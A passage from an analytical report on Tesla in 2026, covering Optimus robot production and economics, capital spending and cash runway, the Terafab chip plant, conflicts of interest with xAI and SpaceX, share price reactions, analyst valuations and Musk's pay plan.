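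Chris Walti, who first led the Optimus team and left in 2022 to found a company that makes non-humanoid factory robots, said in 2025 that humanoids were "multiple orders of magnitude" harder than self-driving cars. He has a competing product to sell, but he also has direct experience of the work. Optimus does have one advantage over Tesla's driving project, because a robot can learn by dropping thousands of parts in a training room without hurting anyone, while a car's mistakes on a public road can injure people.

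### From the first robots to a million a year

Optimus has its own history of missed forecasts:

| Date | Forecast | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Ready for production by 2023 | Tesla was still showing prototypes in 2023 |
| January 2025 | 10,000 robots built in 2025 | Musk admitted in January 2026 that none were doing useful work, Electrek reported |
| April 2026 | Production at Fremont from late July or August | Tesla reported in October that it had begun |
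| April 2026 | Production in Texas from around summer 2027 | The factory was under construction |
| October 2026 | At least a year to reach a rate of 1 million a year | Not yet due |
| December 2026 | Useful robots at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |

Tesla designed the Fremont line to make 1 million robots a year. The line planned for Texas is meant to reach 10 million in the long term, about six times the number of cars Tesla delivered in 2025. In September the Texas factory was a steel frame, and workers were pouring its concrete floors. Tesla's October report described Fremont as an "Early Ramp" and gave no production target, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026). The report lists each factory's installed capacity but has only a dash for Optimus, as Hale (2026) noted in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built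 at Scale by Late 2027*.

The best available figure for output is Lambert's "several hundred" a week in September. Fremont is designed to build a million robots a year, or roughly 20,000 a week. The headline of TechRadar's *'The beginning of The Matrix'* mentions that weekly number, but it is Tesla's target. If "several hundred" means 400, Tesla was building robots at about 2% of the target rate and would have to double its output about every nine weeks to reach it in a year. Electrek points out that the Cybertruck took more than a year to go from first production to meaningful volume, even though Tesla already knew how to build cars.

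Musk's December forecast is compatible with a fairly small business, because he didn't say how many robots "at scale" meant and his October estimate allows Fremont to reach full speed well after 2027. He expects the first outside customers around the end of that year. They would use the robots for dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial work, with homes following as production grows, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026). Modern Robotics & A.I. understood him to mean that robots could be in homes in about a year, a much more ambitious timeline.

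### What Optimus has done by itself

Musk told investors in July that the impressive robot demonstrations on the internet were pre-programmed or remote-controlled, and that no humanoid could yet do general tasks. Some of Tesla's own demonstrations were remote-controlled. In a January 2024 video of Optimus folding a shirt, viewers spotted the gloved hand of the person controlling it. At the Cybercab's unveiling that October, people remotely controlled much of what the robots did with guests.

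Tesla has also published videos of Optimus working, Tesla says, without a remote operator. The robot sorted coloured blocks in 2023, put battery cells into a tray in 2024, and stirred a pot and swept up rubbish in 2025. The videos show that one network can learn several simple tasks, but not how often the robot failed or whether it could do the same things in an unfamiliar room.

Tesla has been slow to give a better demonstration. In April Musk expected to show the third version of Optimus around the middle of the year. In October he promised a video, within a month or two, of the robot doing things nobody had pre-programmed. On 19 November it was still up to two months away, according to 科创板日报's *特斯拉人形机器人或迎新进展* (2026). When Tesla displayed an Optimus in London on 5 and 6 December, the robot waved to visitors, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla Optimus makes its UK public debut at Battersea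 Power Station* (2026).

Tesla has not named any outside customer for Optimus. It says it has shown that its manufacturing process is suitable for commercial products. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the robot can do a job well.

### Rivals with paying customers

Several competitors have already sold humanoid robots or put them to work for other companies. Their figures are self-reported, and most date from late 2025 or January 2026, so the totals have probably grown.

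| Robot | Number | Work for outside customers |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Optimus | Several hundred built a week in September 2026 | None announced |
| Unitree's humanoids | More than 5,500 shipped in 2025 | Sold largely to researchers and universities |
| Agility Robotics' Digit | Small fleets | Moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia by November 2025 |
| Figure 02 | A few at one BMW factory | Loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours by November 2025 |

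Unitree, a Chinese company, is well ahead on sales, but robots in university laboratories don't replace workers. Digit and Figure 02 have done more routine work, which is better evidence of usefulness. Figure's robots loaded about 72 parts an hour, which is production work but only one narrow task. Digit has moved 100,000 containers, which a person moving three a minute could do in about 560 hours.

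Tesla is therefore behind on paid work, though the leaders haven't built a large business either. Lambert notes that XPeng and Boston Dynamics face the same problems with hands, durability and AI. If one of these companies solves them first, Tesla's factories could still help it catch up, because few rivals have its experience of mass-producing complicated machines. That experience would help much less if the software remains the obstacle.

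### When a factory would get its money back

A factory manager would compare the robot's price with the labour it saves:

**Payback in years = price ÷ (hours a year × speed × hourly wage − yearly upkeep)**

Speed here means the robot's output per hour as a share of a person's. The wage includes benefits, and upkeep includes repairs, software, electricity and a share of the cost of a human supervisor.

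At an assumed price of $30,000, an Optimus robot could pay for itself in nine months. Tesla hasn't set a price, but 凤凰网 reports that the cost of building one is approaching the cost Tesla expects for the Cybercab, which sells for $29,990. The estimate also assumes that the robot works two shifts, or 4,000 hours a year, at half a person's speed, replaces labour costing $30 an hour, and needs $20,000 a year in upkeep. It would then do $60,000 worth of work a year and save $40,000 after upkeep.

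All of these figures are assumptions. The table changes them while leaving the others as they were.

| Change | Yearly saving | Payback |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | 9 months |
| Price of $100,000 | $40,000 | 2.5 years |
| A quarter of a person's speed | $10,000 | 3 years |
| One shift, or 2,000 hours | $10,000 | 3 years |
| New hands every two months, at $5,000 a pair | $10,000 | 3 years |
| A quarter of a person's speed and only one shift | −$5,000 | Never |

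How well Optimus works matters more to a buyer than its price. Even at $100,000, the robot would pay for itself fairly quickly if it could work two shifts at half speed. If it is slow and often out of service, it would lose money for its owner even if Tesla gave it away. This is why the durability of its hands matters so much to the business case.

The buyer's calculation also assumes the factory can cut paid labour. A robot that does half of someone's tasks saves little if that person must stay to do the rest. For the repetitive jobs Tesla plans to start with, the buyer should compare Optimus with an ordinary robot arm as well as with a person.

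How much Optimus could add to Tesla's profit depends heavily on how many it sells. If Tesla earned the same 18% gross margin as on its cars, each $30,000 robot would bring in about $5,400 of gross profit. Selling a million a year would bring in $5.4 billion, more than Tesla's net profit in 2025. Selling every robot it could make at September's rate, about 21,000 a year, would bring in roughly $110 million, which is very little for a company of Tesla's size. For now, Optimus adds spending and a chance of a very large business later, while the robotaxis at least have paying riders.

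### How to test the robot

Outsiders could test Musk's description of Optimus by choosing 20 factory tasks that Tesla's engineers hadn't prepared for, explaining each one in words or with a short video, and counting how many the robot completed without remote help. Completing most of them would be strong evidence that Optimus is a general-purpose robot. A polished video of tasks Tesla had chosen would be much weaker evidence, even if nobody was controlling the robot.

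Tesla could settle much of the economic question by using the robots in its own factories before selling any to outside customers. If they paid for themselves in nine months, Tesla would have good reason to use thousands of them, and it could publish how many hours they worked, how often people had to step in, and how long the hands lasted. If the robots still spent most of their time in training at the end of 2027, they would not be ready for customers, even if Fremont was building thousands a week.

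After that, repeat orders would be more informative than first orders, because a large company may buy a few robots out of curiosity. A customer that used 50 robots for a year and then paid full price for 500 more would have shown that the robots were worth the money.

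## Whether Tesla can pay for the investment

Tesla can probably afford several years of heavy investment even if robotaxis and Optimus earn little in that time. It had $45.4 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, slightly more than at the start of the year. Its existing business makes only small profits but produces much more cash than that. The money would run short much sooner if car profits fell while investment kept growing.

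### What the money buys

Tesla's capital expenditure was $8.5 billion in 2025. In January, Tesla forecast about $20 billion for 2026. It raised the forecast to more than $25 billion in April and lowered it back to about $20 billion in October.

Taneja, the finance chief, said in April that Tesla was paying for six factories, some already open, and for more AI computers. Tesla had also begun ordering equipment for a research chip plant and for making solar panels, according to Alvarez's transcript. The table lists the main projects and their progress, mostly as 苏 reported it in October.

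| Project | Progress by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Battery cells and materials, Nevada and Texas | First Megapacks shipped with cells Tesla made in Nevada |
| Megapack factory near Houston | Production under way, with 50 gigawatt-hours a year planned |
| Semi truck factory, Nevada | Production under way |
| Cybercab line, Texas | Production under way, far below capacity |
| Optimus lines | Slow production in Fremont, construction in Texas |
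| AI computers, Texas | About 225 megawatts, with 400 planned by the end of the year |
| Research chip plant, Austin | Construction, with equipment tests planned for the first half of 2027 |

Several of these projects would be useful even if robotaxis failed, because electricity companies would still buy Megapacks and every Tesla needs a battery. The Optimus lines and much of the computing power are riskier, because their value depends on products that don't yet work well enough to sell.

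Capital expenditure also includes the taxis Tesla keeps. A fleet of 100,000 Model Ys would cost about $3.4 billion at the third quarter's average direct cost per car. Tesla could afford that, but a fleet of a million would cost ten times as much unless the Cybercab were far cheaper to build.

### Why Tesla cut the forecast

Taneja attributed the October cut to efficient management of capital spending, according to 财联社's *特斯拉Q3财报* (2026). Reuters' *Tesla cuts spending before potential SpaceX deal* (2026) noted that Tesla did not say what it would spend less on. Haris Khurshid, chief investment officer of Karobaar Capital, told 财联社 that he needed to know whether Tesla was just moving the spending to other quarters or the projects were running late.

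Some evidence supports Taneja's explanation. Tesla acts as its own general contractor on almost all its building work, which could save money, and it started making trucks, Megapacks and robots in its new factories in 2026 as planned. It was clearly building a lot, since the value of its property and equipment rose from $40.6 billion to $50.6 billion in nine months, according to Tesla's *Form 10-Q* (2026).

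But three months earlier, Tesla had put speed ahead of efficiency. Musk told a Barclays analyst in July that he had asked his team to spend as fast as it could "without it being too wasteful", and that he would accept some inefficiency to finish sooner (AllMind). Taneja said on the same call that capital expenditure would rise further in the second half of the year. Instead it fell by 18% in the third quarter, to $4.7 billion, when analysts had expected about $7.5 billion. It would be surprising if Tesla, having put speed first in July, had found savings of almost a fifth by October.

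The AI computers are the clearest sign of delay. Tesla measures them by the electric power they use. Its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) listed about 205 megawatts, and by October the total had grown by only 20. To reach 400 megawatts by the end of the year, Tesla would have to add about 175 in a single quarter.

Some of the apparent slowdown reflects when Tesla pays its bills. At the end of September, it had booked $3.67 billion of equipment and construction it had not yet paid for, up from $2.63 billion in June, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B*. Adding that increase to the third quarter's payments brings the quarter's investment to about $5.8 billion, close to what Tesla paid out in the second quarter.

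Delay and late payment therefore explain the cut better than efficiency does. Taneja also said in October that capital expenditure would keep growing over the next few years, so Tesla has probably moved much of the $5 billion into 2027. Tesla had spent $13 billion by the end of September, so even the lower forecast of $20 billion would require about $7 billion in the fourth quarter, more than it has ever spent in one quarter.

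### Cash and profit

Tesla's free cash flow was negative in only one of the last seven quarters, although its operating income was low in most of them. The figures come from Tesla's quarterly updates and 苏's report on the third quarter.

| Quarter | Operating income ($ billion) | Capital expenditure ($ billion) | Free cash flow ($ billion) | Cash and short-term investments at the end ($ billion) |
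|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 0.40 | 1.49 | 0.66 | 37.0 |
| April–June 2025 | 0.92 | 2.39 | 0.15 | 36.8 |
| July–September 2025 | 1.62 | 2.25 | 3.99 | 41.6 |
| October–December 2025 | 1.41 | 2.39 | 1.42 | 44.1 |
| January–March 2026 | 0.94 | 2.49 | 1.44 | 44.7 |
| April–June 2026 | 0.40 | 5.79 | −1.09 | 43.5 |
| July–September 2026 | 0.72 | 4.73 | 1.53 | 45.4 |

Tesla spent more cash than it generated in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time since early 2024, according to Electrek. Its capital expenditure had more than doubled in three months. That quarter, Tesla earned more from interest on its savings ($422 million) than from its operations ($398 million).

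Operating income is much lower than the cash coming in because some costs don't use cash when Tesla records them. In the third quarter these included $1.85 billion of depreciation (the lost value of factories and equipment Tesla had mostly paid for earlier) and $1.17 billion of pay in shares. Shareholders still bear the cost of that pay, because each new share reduces their part of the company.

Tesla's free cash flow was positive in the third quarter only because of changes in working capital, which covers inventory, unpaid bills and money customers owe. According to Lambert's breakdown, these changes contributed $2.59 billion. Without them, free cash flow would have been about −$1.1 billion, much the same as in the second quarter. A company can raise cash this way by paying suppliers later, for example, but it can't keep extending the delay.

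Operating income fell 56% in the third quarter even though gross profit rose 9% to $5.49 billion, according to 金融界's *现金流回正、资本开支砍20%，特斯拉把钱押给AI和机器人！* (2026). Research and development spending accounted for most of the difference, rising 69% to $2.76 billion. Tesla could cut much of that spending if it had to, so the fall in profit is less alarming than one caused by weaker sales. But cutting research would slow work on the driverless software and Optimus that the new factories depend on.

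### What the cars still contribute

Cars, including regulatory credits, brought in about 69% of Tesla's gross profit in the third quarter of 2026. Excluding the credits, gross profit from cars rose in both the second and third quarters.

| Quarter | Gross profit on cars without credits ($ billion) | Margin without credits | Regulatory credits ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 3.20 | 15.4% | 417 |
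| January–March 2026 | 3.04 | 19.2% | 380 |
| April–June 2026 | 3.32 | 16.3% | 146 |
| July–September 2026 | 3.70 | 18.1% | 113 |

The first quarter's margin was unusually high because of two one-off benefits: Tesla cut its reserve for warranty repairs by about $230 million and received some tariff relief. Without the $230 million, the margin would have been 17.7%. Taneja said in July that the margin would have been about flat between the first two quarters without one-off items, which can be true only if the tariff relief was worth roughly another $230 million.

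Rising interest rates also hurt second-quarter results. Tesla subsidises loans for some customers and records the full cost at sale, so higher rates immediately reduce what it earns on those sales. Tesla credited the third-quarter improvement to a better mix of models and regions and to more FSD subscriptions, though lower average prices offset some of the gain.

Tesla's revenue from regulatory credits fell 73% from a year earlier in the third quarter, because Congress had removed the fines that gave rivals a reason to buy them. At that quarter's rate, Tesla would earn about $450 million a year from credits, roughly $1.5 billion less than in 2025. Higher profit on cars more than made up for the lost credit revenue in the third quarter, which is strong evidence that Tesla can make money from cars without credits.

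The energy business is a less predictable source of money. Its gross margin was 39.5% in the first quarter, 20.4% in the second and about 33% in the third. Large one-off items affected the margin, including more than $200 million of tariff benefits in the first quarter and a warranty charge of about $240 million in the second. Taneja expects the margin to settle in the low to mid 20s, so energy will probably contribute less to the investment plan than it would at the third-quarter margin.

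### How long the cash would last

A simple formula estimates how long Tesla could go on spending more than it brings in:

**Years = cash available ÷ (yearly capital expenditure − yearly cash from operations)**

Tesla's operations generated $18.7 billion in cash in the year to September 2026. Without the third quarter's boost from working capital, the figure is about $16 billion, a reasonable estimate for a year in which car profits hold steady. Tesla needs cash to run its business day to day, so suppose it keeps $15 billion of its $45.4 billion in reserve and can spend the other $30.4 billion.

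In the worse case, gross profit on cars falls by 30%. Excluding credits, that profit was about $13.1 billion in the year to September, so Tesla would lose roughly $4 billion of it a year, and its operations would bring in $12 billion. This could happen fairly easily, since an average price cut of just over 5% would be enough if Tesla sold the same number of cars at the same cost.

Tesla has also arranged to borrow up to $30 billion. The table shows how long the money would last with and without those loans, assuming that robotaxis and robots add no cash.

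| Capital expenditure a year | Car profits steady | Steady, with loans | Car profits down 30% | Down 30%, with loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 7.6 years | 15 years | 3.8 years | 7.6 years |
| $25 billion | 3.4 years | 6.7 years | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |
| $35 billion | 1.6 years | 3.2 years | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

At $25 billion a year, Tesla could invest until early 2030 without borrowing if car profits held steady, or until early 2029 if they fell by 30%. That gives robotaxis at least two years to start contributing. At $35 billion a year, Tesla would have to borrow by 2028 in either case. Taneja said in July that capital expenditure would grow for another two or three years, so the rows for $25 billion and $35 billion are more realistic than the first row.

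These estimates leave out interest and the repayment of existing debt, which was about $9.1 billion in mid-2026, according to Webull (2026). Repaying all of it from savings would shorten the 3.4 years to about 2.4. But Tesla could slow its investment, as it did in the third quarter, or sell new shares. At Tesla's October market value of $1.53 trillion, new shares worth 2% of the company would raise about $30 billion. Selling shares is cheap only while investors believe in the plan, and they may stop just when Tesla most needs the money.

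Being able to pay for the plan doesn't make it a good investment. Spending $25 billion a year for three years would total $75 billion. If capital costs 8% a year, Tesla would need $6 billion of extra profit every year to cover that cost. That equals the profit from about 730,000 robotaxis at the $8,200 a year each assumed earlier, though energy, trucks and robots could supply some of it. Critics therefore have a better case when they question the returns than when they suggest that Tesla might run out of money.

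### The chip plant with SpaceX

Tesla designs its own AI chips but pays other companies, mainly Samsung and TSMC, to make them. Tesla and Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, plan a factory called Terafab that would make chips for Tesla and for SpaceX's data centres. The project begins with the research plant in Austin, which Tesla owns.

Musk wants the research plant to make the patterned masks used to print chips, and to make, package and test processors and memory, all in one building. Engineers could then try a new design and correct it quickly, without waiting for several suppliers. In October he expected the first test chips in May or June 2027.

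Making advanced chips would be new to Tesla, and a large plant for them often costs $20 billion or more, as much as all of Tesla's planned capital expenditure for 2026. The argument for building one depends largely on the chip shortage Musk expects for Optimus. If Optimus sells slowly, or if Samsung and TSMC expand enough to meet demand, Tesla may not need its own plant. It would be sensible to build the research plant first and wait for evidence of demand before paying for a much larger one.

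### The xAI investment and Musk's conflict of interest

In January 2026 Tesla disclosed that it had agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI, the Musk company that makes the Grok chatbot. SpaceX later took over xAI, so Tesla now has a stake in SpaceX. The investment was small compared with Tesla's savings but more than half of its 2025 profit.

The main objection is that Musk has an interest on both sides of the deal. Suppose he owned 20% of Tesla and 40% of the other company, and Tesla paid $100 too much for the other company's shares. He would lose $20 as a Tesla shareholder and gain $40 through the other company, while Tesla's other shareholders would lose $80. This is a problem even if he acts honestly, because anyone in that position would find it hard to judge a price impartially.

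Tesla's shareholders had not clearly endorsed investing in xAI. In a non-binding vote in November 2025, they cast more votes for the investment than against it, but the holders of many shares abstained. The board went ahead two months later. Tesla said it had invested on market terms that other investors in the same funding round had already accepted, and that xAI's software would support Tesla's own work on AI.

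Tesla invested on the same terms as other investors, which is a good answer to the worry that it overpaid. The investment also produced a paper gain of $1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about three-quarters of Tesla's pre-tax profit for the period. But neither fact shows that Tesla's directors would have put $2 billion into xAI if someone else had run it.

Tesla also does business with SpaceX and xAI. It received $573 million from them in 2025, including $143 million for cars it sold to SpaceX, according to Rallies' *Tesla Forecasts Over $25B 2026 Capex as First High-Volume Semi Begins Production* (2026). That was only 0.6% of Tesla's revenue. Brandon Ehrhart, Tesla's general counsel, told investors in July that SpaceX had been "a great partner" and that Tesla had benefited from their dealings.

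Terafab could create a much larger conflict of interest than the xAI investment, because Tesla and SpaceX will have to decide for years who pays for the plant, what each company pays for chips and which gets them first in a shortage. The two companies have each set up a committee of independent directors, without Musk, for their possible merger. Tesla could give a similar committee control over its side of Terafab and publish the main terms, so that shareholders could see whether Tesla was paying for chips that SpaceX would use.

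## How investors responded

Investors valued Tesla at about $1.5 trillion in October 2026, several hundred times its yearly profit, so they were already paying mostly for robotaxis, software and robots. Yet news about the Cybercab seldom moved the share price more than on an ordinary day. Among the year's main events, the share price reacted most on 7 December, when Tesla and SpaceX gave up trying to merge and Tesla's shares fell almost 12%.

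### The share price around each event

Tesla's shares ended 2025 at about $450. They fell to $360.59 on 2 April (StatMuse, 2026), after first-quarter deliveries missed the forecast of 368,900 (CBT News, *Tesla pivots to robotaxis as Q1 deliveries rise 6.3%*). When Tesla reported its results on 22 April, the shares rose about 3.4% in after-hours trading but lost that gain once managers began discussing how much they planned to spend (Quartz, 2026).

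The table compares each move with a typical daily move. Tesla's shares had an annual volatility of 46.7% over the year to August, according to *Tesla Inc. (TSLA) — Price History* (2026). Dividing that figure by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives a typical daily move of about 2.9%.

| News in 2026 | Tesla's shares | Size compared with a typical move |
|---|---|---|
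| Deliveries, 2 April | Down 5.4% | 1.8 times |
| First-quarter results, 22 April | Up 3.4% after hours, then reversed | 1.2 times |
| Cybercab production, 24 April | Up less than 1% before the market opened | Less than 0.3 times |
| Second-quarter results in July | $338.86 on 23 July, $304.18 on 28 July | 2 times, for three days |
| First paid Cybercab rides, 3 September | $362.86 on 21 August, $354.72 just before the October results | 0.1 times, for two months |
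| Third-quarter results, 21 October | Closed at $386.47, then fell over 3% after hours | About 1 time |
| Day after the annual meeting, 4 December | Down 1.3% before the market opened | 0.4 times |
| End of merger talks, 7 December | Down nearly 12% | 4 times |

Investors barely reacted to the start of Cybercab production. By then the shares had lost 17% since the start of the year, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Starts Production of Cybercab Robotaxi, Musk Says* (2026). Tesla had already told investors to expect production in April, so Musk's video about the start of production gave them little new information. Even good news can leave a share price unchanged if investors already expected it.

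Tesla's daily share price moves largely cancelled out in April. The shares ranged between $345.62 and $400.62, according to Convextrade's *Tesla (TSLA) in 2026*, but finished the month 0.1% above where they had started. During the month, Tesla missed its delivery forecast, opened its robotaxi service in two cities, raised its spending plan by $5 billion and started building the Cybercab.

Tesla's shares fell in July to their lowest level since August 2025 (Trading Economics, *Tesla Stock Price Hits 15-week Low*, 2026), just after the company reported much heavier spending and negative free cash flow. They regained all of that loss within four weeks, although Tesla's spending plans had not changed.

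### Allowing for the rest of the market

Tesla's shares also move with those of other technology companies. A common way to allow for this is to subtract the move that the market alone would have caused:

**Unexplained move = Tesla's move − (sensitivity × market's move)**

The sensitivity is how far Tesla's shares usually move when the market moves by 1%. Suppose it is 1.5. The Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November as investors sold AI shares. Tesla's shares would then be expected to fall about 8%, even without any news about Tesla. Anyone who compared Tesla's share price in late October with the price a week later could easily have blamed the third-quarter results for a loss they didn't cause.

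Tesla's shares slipped the morning after the annual meeting, but here too the meeting may not have been the cause. Technology shares were weak generally, partly because of worries about OpenAI's finances, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Falls 1.3% as U.S. Futures Move Lower and Technology Shares Weaken* (2026).

The end of merger talks with SpaceX probably caused most of Tesla's 12% loss on 7 December, but not all of it, because AI shares also fell again that day, according to the German market report *Wall Street Schluss* (2026). Even a 3% fall in the Nasdaq would explain only 4.5 percentage points of the loss if Tesla's shares moved 1.5 times as much as the index. Before the market opened, Tesla was down 8.7% while SpaceX was up 3.5%, according to Free Press Journal's *Tesla And SpaceX End Merger Talks*. A general retreat from technology wouldn't push the two companies in opposite directions.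 Investors seem to have expected the merger to favour Tesla's shareholders at SpaceX's expense.

The merger also makes it harder to credit the robotaxis with Tesla's autumn gains. The shares were at $354.72 shortly before Musk confirmed the talks on 20 October, and closed at $386.47 the next day, before Tesla had published its results. By early December they had gained nearly 14% since he confirmed the talks, according to a Reuters figure that 李 quotes in *特斯拉股东支持马斯克薪酬* (2026). A 12% fall cancels a 14% gain almost exactly (1.14 × 0.88 ≈ 1.00). In those seven weeks Tesla had more than doubled its registered fleet in Texas and begun taking orders for the Cybercab. That news may still have helped, because the shares might otherwise have fallen with other technology stocks, but the share price doesn't clearly show that it did.

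### How analysts split

Analysts rated Tesla more favourably during the summer, though their ratings partly followed the share price. This is based on the ratings page of Google (2026), which counts only analysts who have published a rating in the past three months.

| | Early August 2026 | Around 8 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | 10 | 14 |
| Hold | 15 | 11 |
| Sell | 3 | 2 |
| Share price | $322.08 | $375.00 |
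| Average target price | $382.65 | $402.79 |
| Gain the average target implies | 19% | 7% |

The share of analysts who recommended buying rose from 36% to 52%, while the average gain they expected fell by more than half. *Tesla Reports With 21 Analysts on Hold* (Jadeja, 2026) gives a wider count, with 19 buy recommendations and 21 holds just before the October results. On either count, roughly half of analysts thought the price already reflected most of Tesla's prospects.

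Analysts' price targets varied widely around the average. In October the highest was $550, 22 times GLJ Research's $24.86. Targets for an ordinary carmaker rarely differ by a factor of two, because analysts can look at its sales and margins, but they can't yet do that for most of what Tesla's shareholders are paying for.

Some analysts also changed their minds abruptly. In June, Bernstein raised its rating from the equivalent of a sell to the equivalent of a buy, skipping neutral, and the shares rose 4.6% that day, according to Griffin (2026) in *Tesla (NASDAQ:TSLA) Trading Up 4.6% Following Analyst Upgrade*. In July, RBC set a target of $500, citing both robotaxis and a possible takeover by SpaceX, according to the German report *Tesla*. The takeover argument has since failed.

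The $391.09 target price from Jadeja's site, 24/7 Wall St., was only partly an independent estimate, because half of its weighting came from what other people already thought Tesla was worth. The site gave a weight of 50% to a price calculated from expected earnings, 30% to the average of other analysts' targets and 20% to a figure identical to the current share price. It then added 5% to the result.

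### How the models divide Tesla's value

In June, JPMorgan's Rajat Gupta forecast that Tesla's earnings per share would rise from about $1.95 in 2026 to about $7.50 in 2030, Reuters reported. He set a share price target of $475, which is 63 times his 2030 earnings forecast. If investors in 2030 paid only 30 times earnings, which would still be generous for a large company, the shares would be worth $225, or 42% less than on 21 October. Gupta's target therefore makes sense only if investors in 2030 still expect rapid growth.

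He has since become more cautious about the price, cutting his target to $415 at the start of October before raising it to $430. None of these figures is broken down between robotaxis and robots.

Morgan Stanley's analyst Andrew Percoco did make that separation in December 2025, when he valued Tesla at $425 a share:

| Business | Value per share | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Making and selling cars | $55 | 13% |
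| FSD and other services for car owners | $145 | 34% |
| Robotaxis | $125 | 29% |
| Energy | $40 | 9% |
| Optimus | $60 | 14% |

Percoco estimated that the businesses that earned almost all of Tesla's 2025 revenue accounted for less than a quarter of its value. Percoco valued the driving software at $145 a share, more than the taxis. With 3.96 billion shares, that is about $574 billion, or more than 700 times the roughly $0.8 billion a year that subscriptions bring in. The estimate therefore depends on Tesla gaining many more subscribers, charging higher prices, or both.

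In 2024, ARK Invest used a model that relied almost entirely on robotaxis to forecast a Tesla share price of $2,600 in 2029. At that price, and with the current number of shares, Tesla would be worth more than $10 trillion. Tesla had only about 1,300 robotaxis running in December 2026, so it would need to grow extremely fast for three years to come close to that value.

ARK and GLJ disagree mostly about whether robotaxis will become a large business at all. JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley differ from ARK mainly over how soon that will happen and how large the business will be. Better data on individual cities could narrow their differences with ARK fairly quickly, but it would take years of profits to settle the dispute between ARK and GLJ.

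### How much profit the price requires

The exact number of Tesla shares is uncertain. The annual report gives 3.75 billion, which appears to include about 424 million that Musk receives only if he meets the targets in his pay plan. By December the total was higher. EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026) reports that a merger would have required at least 1.98 billion votes, just over half of all shares, which implies a total of about 3.96 billion. Tesla's market value of $1.53 trillion in October implies the same number.

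Excluding Musk's unearned shares, Tesla was worth $1.37 trillion at the 21 October closing price of $386.47. This value is based on about 3.54 billion shares, the number left after subtracting Musk's unearned shares from 3.96 billion. The annual report's share count, with the same exclusion, would give a value about 6% lower.

Tesla earned roughly $3.1 billion after tax in the four quarters to September 2026, assuming a tax rate of about 25% on its second-quarter profit. Investors were therefore paying around 440 times a year's profit for its shares. The multiple was even higher for Tesla's ordinary business, because the second-quarter profit included a $1 billion paper gain on its stake in SpaceX.

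A price-to-earnings ratio exaggerates how expensive the shares are if profits are low because Tesla is investing heavily. A fairer method starts by assuming that the existing business recovers. If its profit returned to the 2022 level of about $12.6 billion, four times the recent level, and investors valued the business at 20 times that profit, it would be worth $252 billion. Adding Tesla's savings and subtracting its debt brings the total to about $288 billion.

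The remaining $1.08 trillion, or 79% of the price, depends on robotaxis, robots and any other new business. Percoco's figures for software, taxis and robots make up 78% of his total, so this method isn't unusually harsh on Tesla.

The profit needed to justify that gap depends on when it arrives and what investors will then pay for it:

**Yearly profit needed = gap × (1 + discount rate)^years ÷ multiple**

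The discount rate is the yearly return that investors require for waiting and taking risks. The multiple is the price they would pay for the mature business divided by its yearly profit. At a discount rate of 8% and a multiple of 25, robotaxis would have to earn about $63 billion a year after tax within five years to justify the whole gap. That is nearly 17 times Tesla's total profit in 2025.

The table shows how many robotaxis Tesla would need to earn the profit. One column uses the earlier assumption that each robotaxi earns $8,200 a year. The other uses $32,400, which each would earn if Tesla met its cost target of $0.30 a mile and still charged $1.20. Both amounts are before tax at 21%.

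| Assumptions | Profit needed a year, after tax | Robotaxis at $8,200 each | Robotaxis at $32,400 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years, 8%, multiple of 25 | $63 billion | 9.8 million | 2.5 million |
| Ten years instead of five | $93 billion | 14.4 million | 3.6 million |
| Discount rate of 12% | $76 billion | 11.7 million | 3.0 million |
| Multiple of 40 | $40 billion | 6.1 million | 1.5 million |
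| Robots and software justify half the gap | $32 billion | 4.9 million | 1.2 million |

The most favourable combination still requires more than a million robotaxis, each earning four times as much as the first illustration assumed. Waymo had 3,500 cars in June. To justify its share price, Tesla therefore needs not only a successful taxi business but also very low costs, fares that don't fall with them, and some combination of a huge fleet and a valuable robot.

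The 7 December fall in the share price eases these requirements only a little. At $355 a share, the same method gives a required profit of about $57 billion a year. The table also leaves out the effect of Musk's share award. If Tesla grew enough to justify the price, he would probably earn some of his 424 million shares, and the other shareholders would have to split the gains with him.

The shares could still be worth their price, because a shareholder may accept a high chance of losing money for a small chance of a very large gain. If Tesla had a 15% chance of being worth $10 trillion in today's money and would otherwise be worth $288 billion, its expected value would be about $1.74 trillion, more than investors were paying. At a 5% chance, the expected value would be only $0.77 trillion. Reasonable people could believe either probability, which helps explain why price targets for Tesla's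 shares include both $24.86 and $550.

### Musk's pay plan

In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay plan for Musk that could be worth up to $1 trillion, according to NBR's *Tesla shareholders say yes to Elon Musk’s $1.8tr pay package* (2025), whose headline gives the sum in New Zealand dollars. The plan divides about 424 million shares into 12 equal parts, which Musk has ten years to earn. For each part, he has to raise Tesla's market value to a new level, from $2 trillion for the first to $8.5 trillion for the last, and meet one of the plan's operating targets.

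| Target | What the plan requires | Tesla's position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars delivered since Tesla began | 20 million | About 10 million |
| FSD subscriptions | 10 million | 1.74 million |
| Robotaxis in commercial service | 1 million | About 1,300 |
| Robots delivered | 1 million | None to outside customers |
| Adjusted profit before interest, tax and depreciation | $50 billion a year, rising to $400 billion | About $16 billion at the third quarter's rate |

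Musk had earned none of the award's 12 parts by May 2026, and his realised pay for 2025 was zero, according to Prokerala's *Tesla shareholders to vote on Musk board seat* (2026). Tesla still had to report his 2025 pay as $158.36 billion, more than its revenue for the year. That figure is an accounting estimate of what the award might be worth. Musk must generally hold any shares he earns for five years.

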